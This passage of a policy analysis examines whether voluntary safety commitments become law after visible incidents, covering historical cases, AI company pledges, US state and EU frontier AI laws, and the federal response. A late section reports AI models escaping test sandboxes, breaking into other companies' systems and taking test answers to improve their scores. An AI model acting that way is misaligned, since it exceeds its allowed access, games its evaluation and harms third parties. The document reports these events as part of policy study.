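| Grid reliability law counted as too late | 22 | 2.7 | 8 |
| Only promises made since 1985 | 42 | 4.8 | 9 |

The grid law should have its own row because Congress enacted it only six days before the two-year limit, and counting it as late would lower the ratio by a third. The boiler case fell just outside the limit.

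The last row is the most useful for a modern industry. Promises made since 1985 have become law at about 5 percent a year without a recent incident, twice the rate for the whole set. Much of the gap comes from boilers, medicines, the grid and recombinant DNA, which together spent more than 150 years with neither a recent incident nor a law. The newer rate is still slow, implying about a one in five chance of becoming law within five years if no incident occurs.

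The acceleration claim holds under all of these changes, but the count can't separate an incident's effect from that of whatever else was happening at the time. Bhopal prompted both the promise and the law on chemical emergency planning.

### Birkland's four kinds of disaster

In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland starts with events and examines which of them changed the political agenda, comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (2005), he sets out the model. Attention to a disaster depends on news coverage, deaths and damage, how widely the event is felt, how many groups mobilise to discuss it, and the tone of the debate about existing policy. He also examined testimony to Congress. Some witnesses at earthquake hearings discussed the national programme for reducing earthquake damage, while those at hurricane hearings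 mostly discussed relief money.

According to Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, the book found that coverage and damage were associated with more attention, but that the internal politics of each field made a large difference to what followed. The *Exxon Valdez* spill influenced policy because its damage was highly visible and caused public outrage. Birkland found that Three Mile Island, whose effects were intangible, influenced policy less. The nuclear emergency planning rule is consistent with this finding, because an agency could adopt it alone while Congress remained split over nuclear power as a whole.

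Earthquakes and hurricanes make a more useful comparison, because both cause obvious harm. Birkland lists California laws and programmes with the earthquake that led to each. Twelve of them have a date and a single named earthquake. The median lag for these is one calendar year, and ten of the twelve came within two calendar years, which is close to the figures for technology law. Birkland found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that had as much influence on state policy. Congress created a national earthquake programme in 1977 but did not create a comparable one for windstorms until 2004.

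Birkland gives several reasons for the difference between earthquakes and hurricanes. Earthquake engineers and seismologists formed a large profession that kept pressing for a programme between disasters, while hurricane specialists were few. Large earthquakes kept hitting the same state. People also dread earthquakes more because nobody can forecast them. Finally, engineers can strengthen buildings against earthquakes, while protection from hurricanes often means restricting where people build, which is unpopular. The first reason fits the technology cases well, because experts had a finished plan before most of the reactive laws were passed.

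He mostly measures attention, however, which is only a step towards a law. His list of earthquake laws also includes only laws that passed, so it can be used to check how long laws took after an earthquake, but not how often earthquakes led to laws. Some disaster laws also don't closely follow a disaster. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland calls a 1993 law on moving people out of flood-prone areas a direct response to that year's Midwest floods, but traces the Disaster Mitigation Act of 2000 to the shortcomings of a 1988 law.

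### The drug law of 1938 as a test

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, by Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, examines the best-known example in detail, using the papers of Senator Copeland, the FDA, the American Medical Association and the congressional committees. It takes on the "tragedy narrative" of regulation, a rival to the theory that industries capture their regulators. In that narrative, a dramatic event provokes a public outcry, which pushes elected officials to regulate.

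According to the FDA's own history, public outcry reshaped the drug provisions and propelled the whole bill through Congress. The agency adds that other health bills, both earlier and later, also reached a president only after a disaster. In Ballentine's account, the bill was nearly ready by 1937 because the two sides had resolved most of their arguments, but Congress had stalled.

Cavers gives reasons to doubt the role of public outcry. He suspected that only a small fraction of the public knew a new law existed. Five months after it passed, consumer organisations around the country were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of the bill. He also thought the industries had never planned to defeat the bill outright and wanted a weak law that looked acceptable. They had spent years building goodwill through advertising, and feared that defeating the bill would convince customers they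 had something to hide.

If Cavers is right, the deaths influenced the law less through public outrage than through a few officials who knew how to use them to get it passed. MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives* supports this. The agriculture secretary's report presented the deaths as avoidable and set out principles for a new law, and legislators redrafted the stalled bill on that basis. According to *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Carpenter's later book on the FDA also describes officials who exploited opportunities to expand the agency's influence. Cavers had helped draft the original bill and admitted he was biased. But his bias should have led him to exaggerate public support, so his evidence that there was little of it is fairly credible.

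The 1938 case counts as weaker evidence that incidents speed up legislation than its fame suggests, because some law was probably coming anyway.

### Does alarming news drive AI rules?

According to an analysis posted on an internet forum in 2026, disasters usually lead to regulation, but alarming news may not explain the recent growth in AI rules. Regulators may also respond to a technology's prominence, not only to signs of danger. The analysis combined a database of worldwide news articles with Google search data and a hand-made list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025, for AI and nuclear energy. AI regulatory events rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 to 1.00 a month afterwards. The later period also had the most favourable sustained news coverage of AI and the largest jump in searches. The volume of coverage added no predictive power once search interest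 was taken into account. Searches predicted favourable coverage, but not the other way round.

The finding that rules multiplied without a disaster is important and probably right. The explanation is much weaker, because the comparison rests on a single turning point and many things besides the tone of the news changed after November 2022. The stated rates imply only about 50 AI events in the whole decade, and the list mixes binding laws with other official acts. Several of these events also had earlier origins, such as the EU's AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021.

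Average tone is a poor measure of alarm, too. Suppose 200 of 1,000 articles a month are frightening, and coverage then grows to 10,000 articles, 1,500 of them frightening. The average tone has become more cheerful, but readers see more than seven times as many frightening articles. The forum analysis reports that the debate shifted towards risks after ChatGPT's launch, and that its tests could not show whether public attention leads to regulation or merely rises alongside it.

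The analysis's most important limitation for the three claims is that it doesn't measure accidents or attacks, so it can't compare the months after an incident with other months. It does suggest that an impressive new product can put a technology on the agenda without hurting anyone, much as the birth of Louise Brown did for embryo research. Its timings also match the pipeline case in showing that a regulator with existing powers can act sooner than lawmakers can agree on a new law. Italy's privacy regulator used its existing powers against ChatGPT about 120 days after the launch, while EU negotiators needed 373 days to settle the AI Act.

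### Are the cases hand-picked?

These 26 cases were chosen mostly because historians and lawyers had already written about them, and are not a random sample of all safety promises. Whether they can prove anything depends on the claim.

One genuine counterexample, however the researcher found it, refutes the claim that voluntary safety commitments become law only after visible incidents. Finding more cases that fit the claim won't help, so anyone defending it must explain away every counterexample. Showing that hackers had attacked the grid before its cyber standards became binding, for instance, would not be enough, because the laws on chemical plants and British embryo research would still be counterexamples.

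The objection is a serious one for the yearly rates. People forget incidents that changed nothing, as they have largely forgotten jake, and each one would add as many as two years without a law to the count. Nine more such incidents would cut the rate after an incident from 28 to 14 laws per 100 years. It would take almost a hundred to bring it down to the rate for other years, which is hard to believe with only 15 promises. Including the missing incidents would probably lower the ratio between the two rates, perhaps from 12 to 5 or 6.

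The tally also misses many rules passed without an incident, because few historians write about them. For example, it includes only two of the many rules that made parts of Responsible Care compulsory. This makes law without an incident look rarer than it is. But the tally also leaves out promises that companies quietly abandoned, almost none of which can have become law, and that makes law without an incident look more common than it is. Nobody has the data to say which effect is larger, so forecasters should treat the 2 to 5 percent a year for quiet times as a starting point and be ready to change it substantially when they have specific evidence about a bill.

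## Which AI commitments are already law

Frontier AI companies made their main public safety promises between 2023 and 2025. Several of these promises are already legal duties in California and the European Union, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that apply from 2027. All of these laws passed before July 2026, when AI companies began to disclose that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

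### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- test models for dangerous abilities by attacking them, known as red-teaming, with help from outsiders
- share information about risks with governments and each other
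- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds and that a thief could copy
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- label AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can do, where they fail and how the companies tested them
- study risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

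At first, the commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

The second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories agreed to publish a *safety framework*, a document describing which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws and promises by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 20 signatories. It ranks the Seoul text among the least demanding of the nine it examines, probably because officials negotiated it with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

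Some companies have since loosened their promises. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, and OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025. The new framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones.

### About half kept, as far as outsiders can tell

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

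The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed a year later than most of the others.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and eleven of them scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, which is impossible if, as it reports, eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. The average score for rewarding outsiders who find flaws was 34 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The companies scored highest on labelling, averaging 92 percent, but half of them made no audio or image models and so kept that promise by default. The other half averaged 84 percent.

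A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. The scores therefore measure what outsiders can check and probably understate what companies do. They also don't show whether the pledges changed anything, because the companies with high scores may have already been doing what they pledged. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten.

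Grades for the Seoul commitments are no better. CSIS cites a watchdog group's tracker that gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading companies a C or worse.

### Four laws and whom they cover

| Law | Companies covered | Dates | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Signed 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
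| New York, RAISE Act | Same | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; in force 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | Signed 6 July 2026; in force 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions | Adopted June 2024; duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

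The thresholds count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one. CSIS, using May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI, found three models above the American threshold and about fifteen more above only the EU's. The true numbers are probably higher, since companies rarely publish how many operations they use in training. California's law also counts the computing a company uses to refine a model after its first training run.

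The American fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue at which most of the duties begin. New York's law originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The figures for Illinois come from a summary by Carahsoft, a government technology supplier.

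In California, only the attorney general can sue for the fines, and only large developers are liable for them. Smaller developers must also report serious incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to. New York and Illinois can't fine anyone under their laws before 2027, and the European AI Office, which supervises frontier models for the EU, gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026. There has been little time to see how strictly any of the four laws will be applied.

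The AI Act describes its duties in broad terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's chapter on safety and security, according to METR, a research group that tests AI models. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, still has to show the AI Office by other means that it complies with the Act.

| Commitment | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
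|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | From 2027 | From 2028 | Code: send it to the AI Office and follow it; publish a summary if needed |
| Evaluate models | Publish summaries of the tests the company's own framework calls for | Same | Same | Required by the Act |
| Report incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours | Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
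| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Not in this law | Yes | Yes, under a separate directive |
| Secure model weights | Describe and follow the company's own practices | Same | Same, from 2028 | Required by the Act; minimum level in the Code |
| Outside assessment | Disclose how far outsiders took part | Same | Yearly audit of procedures, from 2028 | Code: outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Label AI output | Separate law | Not in this law | Not in this law | Another part of the Act |

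### A duty to follow one's own plan

The safety framework, the central promise of the Seoul commitments, is now the central duty in all three American laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, reduces the danger, protects the weights and manages risks from models it uses only internally. New York's law lists the same topics but requires the company to describe its approach "in detail".

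None of the states sets a required level of safety for models, and a company can loosen its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This rule would have allowed OpenAI's April 2025 revision. However, a company can't publish a strict framework and then ignore it. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. In 2023, applying the FTC's ban on deception to a broken AI safety promise required some legal argument, but California now prohibits such breaches directly.

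Illinois also requires large developers to keep a disclosure statement on file with the state in order to operate a frontier model there. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day. The requirement falls short of a licence because officials don't have to approve the model.

John Bailey defends the American approach in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) makes a related case for SB 53. It argues that governments that act early may lock in bad rules and those that wait may leave people exposed, so the law makes companies produce evidence that lawmakers can use in later laws. Both arguments are reasonable for a first law, but they depend on officials being able to check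 what companies tell them, which is the weakest part of the American laws.

### Testing and outside checks

The EU requires companies to evaluate their frontier models. The American laws do so indirectly. They require a large developer to publish a summary of the risk assessments its own framework calls for, with the results, before or when it releases a new model. A developer whose framework calls for few tests would have few to report.

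In 2023 the companies promised red-teaming by outsiders as well as by their own staff. Legislators have tried several times to make outside testing a legal duty, and have mostly failed. California legislators added outside checks to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them before the final vote. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) shows that New York's law still required a yearly independent audit when the governor signed it in December 2025. The amended law does not require one. Both states now only require companies to disclose how much outsiders were involved.

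Illinois kept its audit requirement, so from 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, give it the material it needs, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes these as the first mandatory safety audits of frontier models in the United States. METR's narrower reading fits the statute better. The auditor checks whether the company wrote its framework, followed it and published the required reports. Nobody has to check whether the model is safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

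The EU's Code goes further on substance. It recommends giving evaluators at least 20 working days with a model before release and calls for independent evaluators for new models. A company may skip independent evaluation if the model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find qualified evaluators. Industry complained that even this went beyond the Act.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

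California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, as does the European rule on data breaches. If someone's life is in imminent danger, all three states require a report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The deadlines matter less than the definition, which covers only four kinds of event:

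- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a company loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

"Catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a model broke into another company's computers, the incident would usually fall outside this definition unless the model hurt someone, caused enormous damage or deceived its own developer. The theft of a model's weights would also fall outside it if nobody was hurt, but the EU's Code would require a company to report that theft within five days.

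California's breach notification law of 2002 made more incidents public, which helped later laws to pass. The AI laws are unlikely to have the same effect soon, because companies report incidents to the state and the reports are exempt from public records requests. California's emergency office must publish anonymised totals every year from 1 January 2027, and New York's new AI office must do the same from 2028. Legislators elsewhere will learn how many incidents there were, but not which companies had them.

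Large developers must also send the states regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These are normally due every three months. In California a company can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it. The White House pledges had no clear equivalent to this duty, since they focused on models that the public would use.

### Whistleblowers, stolen weights and labels

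California protects AI whistleblowers, although neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments mention them. A developer may not punish employees responsible for managing serious risks if they warn the attorney general, federal authorities or their managers about a specific and substantial danger. Older state law protects other employees who report a violation. Illinois has similar rules, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that Connecticut adopted comparable protections starting in October 2026. New York dropped such protections from the RAISE Act, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) page lists no section on them. Whistleblower protection costs a company very little, which may explain why it spread without a prior voluntary commitment.

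The promise to secure model weights had the least public evidence behind it, but it has become law anyway. The American state laws again require companies to describe their practices and follow them. The EU's Code requires signatories to protect their weights from at least criminals and other non-government attackers, their own staff, and a model that tries to copy itself out. It doesn't require them to keep out a hostile government's spies.

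Labelling rules concern deception and fake images more than catastrophes, so they belong to a different political argument. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 853, on AI transparency, in October 2025 (Center Forward, 2026). The EU AI Act also requires AI-generated content to be marked so that computers can detect it.

The remaining White House promises have mostly stayed voluntary. The state laws don't require companies to share information about dangers with their competitors, pay outsiders who find flaws, or work on climate change.

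### What legislators cited

In 2024 California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and put duties on companies that rent out computing power. Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) on 17 June 2025. An analysis by the California Legislature describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the experts' recommendations with a "very light-touch approach".

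None of the 16 findings that open SB 53 cites a past accident or attack. They mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control only as possibilities. Criminals had used AI models before September 2025, but the findings don't rely on that either. One finding cites the experts' report and testimony about advances in AI capabilities. Another notes that the major developers have "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as a best practice, but that not all of them report enough. Legislatures rarely state in the law itself, as this one does, that they are making a voluntary commitment mandatory.

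According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced most of the RAISE Act's text and repeats California's finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word.

Illinois is a harder case. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the bill had cleared the legislature by 29 May 2026, so the disclosures that began in July can't have caused it. Two earlier events might have. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to break into a small number of organisations, with the model doing most of the work. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of another model, Mythos, because it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. This second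 event was a warning and involved no harm.

No evidence ties the Illinois law to either event. Its text follows California's and New York's laws, and its yearly audit also appears in another bill from the same session, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*. The sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said she wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Under the recording rules, the law counts as "unclear" because it followed a partly matching intrusion without a proven link, though "anticipatory" is more likely to be correct.

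The EU added its duties on frontier models to a bill that the Commission had proposed in 2021, before most people had heard of such models. CSIS traces the change to the arrival of ChatGPT. Like Louise Brown's birth, which led to the British law on embryo research, ChatGPT's arrival was a success that had hurt nobody.

The three state laws should count as one case, as the 49 state breach laws did, because they share definitions, thresholds and whole paragraphs. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes them as what appears to be a deliberately coordinated set.

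California acted 26 months after the first White House pledges, which is fast. Promises made since 1985 became law at a rate of about 5 percent a year when there had been no recent incident, which gives roughly a 10 percent chance of a law within 26 months. But that rate mostly describes one legislature at a time, and AI companies face 50 states and the EU. The GW Regulatory Studies Center counts nearly 1,200 AI bills in the states, of which about 150 became law. With so many attempts, one state moving quickly is less surprising.

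### Did the laws only copy what companies already did?

Someone who thinks visible incidents are necessary could reply that these laws hardly count, because they mostly require companies to continue their existing practices. Much evidence supports this description of the laws. CSIS finds that state bills mirroring industry practice have passed, while the most demanding ones have failed. Lawmakers dropped the shutdown requirement after SB 1047, New York cut its fines by 90%, and two of the three states dropped audits.

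Some of the companies also wanted these laws. Anthropic published a proposal for a transparency law while the states were debating theirs, and it supported SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of the Illinois law, including its audit provision, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. But a California State Assembly analysis lists two trade groups that opposed SB 53 and three more that opposed it unless it was amended.

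However, the reply fails as a defence of the claim that visible incidents are necessary, because a law that copies a voluntary commitment and adds a fine is what hardening means. NERC's reliability standards became binding in the same way, and they count as hardening too.

The reply also overstates how much companies were already doing. On average, they could show that they had kept about half of their White House promises. A duty that OpenAI can meet with almost no extra work may require real changes at a company that had published very little. Several duties were also new to every company, including reports to state agencies by a deadline, summaries of internal risks and, from 2028, the Illinois audit.

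The argument that commitments need an incident to become law is strongest for expensive commitments. No US legislature has yet forced a frontier AI company to do something the leading companies strongly opposed. California's SB 1047 would have done so, but the governor vetoed it. AI companies may also sue if a law goes far beyond their pledges, as carmakers did over the braking standard. The state laws show that some commitments can become law without an incident, but they don't show that expensive ones can. The most demanding promise made in Seoul, to withhold a model whose risks the company can't control, still binds a company only as far as its own framework does.

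A second weakness is that the state laws may not last in their present form. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. All three states also let companies meet some duties by following an equivalent federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026. The main federal addition that October was another voluntary pact, which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a path towards self-regulation.

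### Case records

| Field | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | White House pledges, July 2023; Seoul, May 2024; company frameworks | Same | Same | White House pledges; the Act and the Seoul commitments took shape at about the same time |
| Ready proposal | SB 1047, 2024; expert report, June 2025 | The RAISE bill; SB 53 for the amended text | SB 53, RAISE Act and another Illinois bill | Commission proposal, April 2021, without duties specific to frontier models |
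| Incident | None cited | None cited | None cited; Claude intrusions, November 2025, partial match; Mythos, April 2026, warning without harm | None; ChatGPT's success |
| Law | 29 September 2025; framework, reports, whistleblower protection; fines | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026; framework and faster reports; fines | 6 July 2026; similar duties plus a yearly audit; fines | June 2024; evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity; fines |
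| Entry into force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| Verdict | Anticipatory: the findings cite voluntary frameworks and expert advice | Anticipatory: passed in June 2025, with a later text copied from California | Unclear under the rules; probably anticipatory | Anticipatory, after a surprising new product |

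## What the AI incidents of 2026 changed

California, New York and Illinois had already passed frontier AI laws when AI companies began to disclose in July 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. The federal government had only voluntary programmes and unpassed bills, so its response is a test of whether visible incidents turn voluntary commitments into law. By early December the White House had brokered a new voluntary pact and members of Congress had written several tougher bills, but Congress had passed none of them.

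### Washington before July

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a government institute test their major new models before and after release. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had no power to punish a company that stopped cooperating.

President Trump's administration spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security and trying to override state AI laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the administration's change of position to April 2026, when Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do to computer systems. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking some AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to review their frontier models before release. The National Security Agency was to lead the reviews and look for hacking abilities.

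The June order was probably a response to a warning rather than to harm. Mythos had hurt nobody, and the reviews were to look for the ability that had made it famous. The hackers' use of Claude that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 had done harm but prompted no similar order. In December 2025, Trump signed an order directed against state AI laws. But the June order created no duty, so it doesn't count as hardening.

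Ten days later the government did use legal force. The Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5, an Anthropic model of the same class as Mythos, and barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to it. Bullock writes that in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. He calls this a "de facto licensing regime" built on powers that weren't designed for AI, with no due process for the company. The controls applied to one company's model and set no general rule, so they don't count as hardening either. They show that officials who already have a power they can use may act on a warning alone, whereas TSA waited for the Colonial attack.

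Congress also had proposals ready. In autumn 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In early June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits with a three-year ban on state laws about AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

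Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that the Mythos announcement had persuaded her to support the bill. Her explanation is close to smoking-gun evidence that an event changed her position, but the event was a demonstration, not an attack.

The companies also had their own proposals. A critique by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) shows that by June OpenAI had published a blueprint for a federal law that included severe-risk evaluations, outside audits and safety conditions for government purchases. Anthropic told Politico that it had been promoting its own framework to federal and state lawmakers since June.

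None of this had become federal law. As of its 16 June update, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

### Break-ins during safety tests

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test materials, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent appeared to have attacked it earlier that week. It did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that the attackers were two of its own models (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). One was OpenAI's most capable public model at the time, and the other was unreleased.

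OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills, without the usual safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models escaped, inferred that Hugging Face probably held the answers to the test, and took them from its database. OpenAI found no sign of any goal beyond a better score. Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack before OpenAI contacted it. OpenAI said it would tighten its research controls even if that slowed its work.

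Similar incidents soon emerged at other companies. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cyber tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt to hide their actions. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) reported a case at Meta, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

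The known harm was modest. The models gained access they should not have had and took some data, and other companies had to investigate and repair the damage. No company reported an injury, and no essential service failed. These events count as visible incidents because they were real intrusions that made national news, but they fall far short of the strict definition used in the case counts.

The break-ins happened inside companies' own testing programmes, and at least one of the models had not been released. A government review shortly before release would have come too late to prevent them. Rules on how companies contain and monitor models during development fit these incidents much better.

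The disclosures also resemble the data breach announcements that followed ChoicePoint's in 2005, except that the law had required ChoicePoint to disclose its breach. The AI companies mostly disclosed voluntarily, because California's definition of a critical safety incident usually excludes break-ins that injure nobody. If they come to believe that disclosure leads to regulation, they may disclose less next time.

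### A framework, a pact and some deadlines

On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's disclosure, an official confirmed that the administration had finished its voluntary framework for testing new models. The official gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and the White House did not publish the framework. The June order had already called for it, so the incidents did not cause it. They could have changed its contents, but outsiders can't check that.

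In September OpenAI called for mandatory federal rules. The break-in at Hugging Face may have influenced the timing, but OpenAI's blueprint from June shows that the company already supported regulation.

On 29 September, 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure, six companies signed a safety accord with the White House: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business. Its four commitments had no dates or penalties. After the Colonial attack, TSA took 20 days to replace voluntary guidelines with binding orders. The White House took more than three times as long to obtain another set of promises, although it had shown in June that it could restrict a model.

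The dates came on 3 December, after the companies met a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
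| A plan, with dates, for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Basic internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members, if possible | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the last item is only an aim. Even so, the promise to hire an auditor goes further than the state laws, none of which requires an audit before 2028. A dated promise is also easier for journalists and regulators to check than the general pledges of 2023.

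The incidents plausibly contributed to the pact. Internal monitoring and technical controls are sensible responses to AI models that escape from tests, and the June order had concentrated on reviews before release. But the evidence is only timing and subject matter, so it only weakly supports this link. Companies and their employees were also publicly asking for slower development that summer. The companies might also have signed a pact to head off the bills in Congress, as the model of Maxwell and colleagues would predict.

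Companies may also be under more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as in effect requiring approval before release. After the export controls on Fable 5, companies have reason to cooperate even when no rule obliges them to, much as nuclear utilities cooperated with their industry body because a regulator backed it. A future administration could drop the arrangement without asking Congress.

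### The FRONTIER Act arrives two days later

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the timing was mostly a coincidence. The bill reworked parts of the June draft after seven weeks of comments, according to Capitol Releases. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a print time of 10:56 on the morning after the disclosure, which left little time to add new ideas.

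The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of companies. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on its risks and report serious incidents. "Large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to follow a published safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Companies in the third tier, which starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would need a licensed evaluator to judge whether their precautions were adequate. This goes beyond the Illinois audit, which checks whether a company followed its own procedures.

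The fines are much larger than those under state law. A breach could cost up to $1 million a day, or $30 million over 30 days, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. The company could demand a hearing and go to court, but defying an order could cost it $10 million a day. Bullock's list of the June draft's main safety provisions does not include this power. The export controls on Fable 5 more likely prompted the addition than the Hugging Face break-in did, because they came early enough to influence the bill and showed what happens without a clear procedure. The bill would make the Secretary's orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an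 imminent catastrophic risk.

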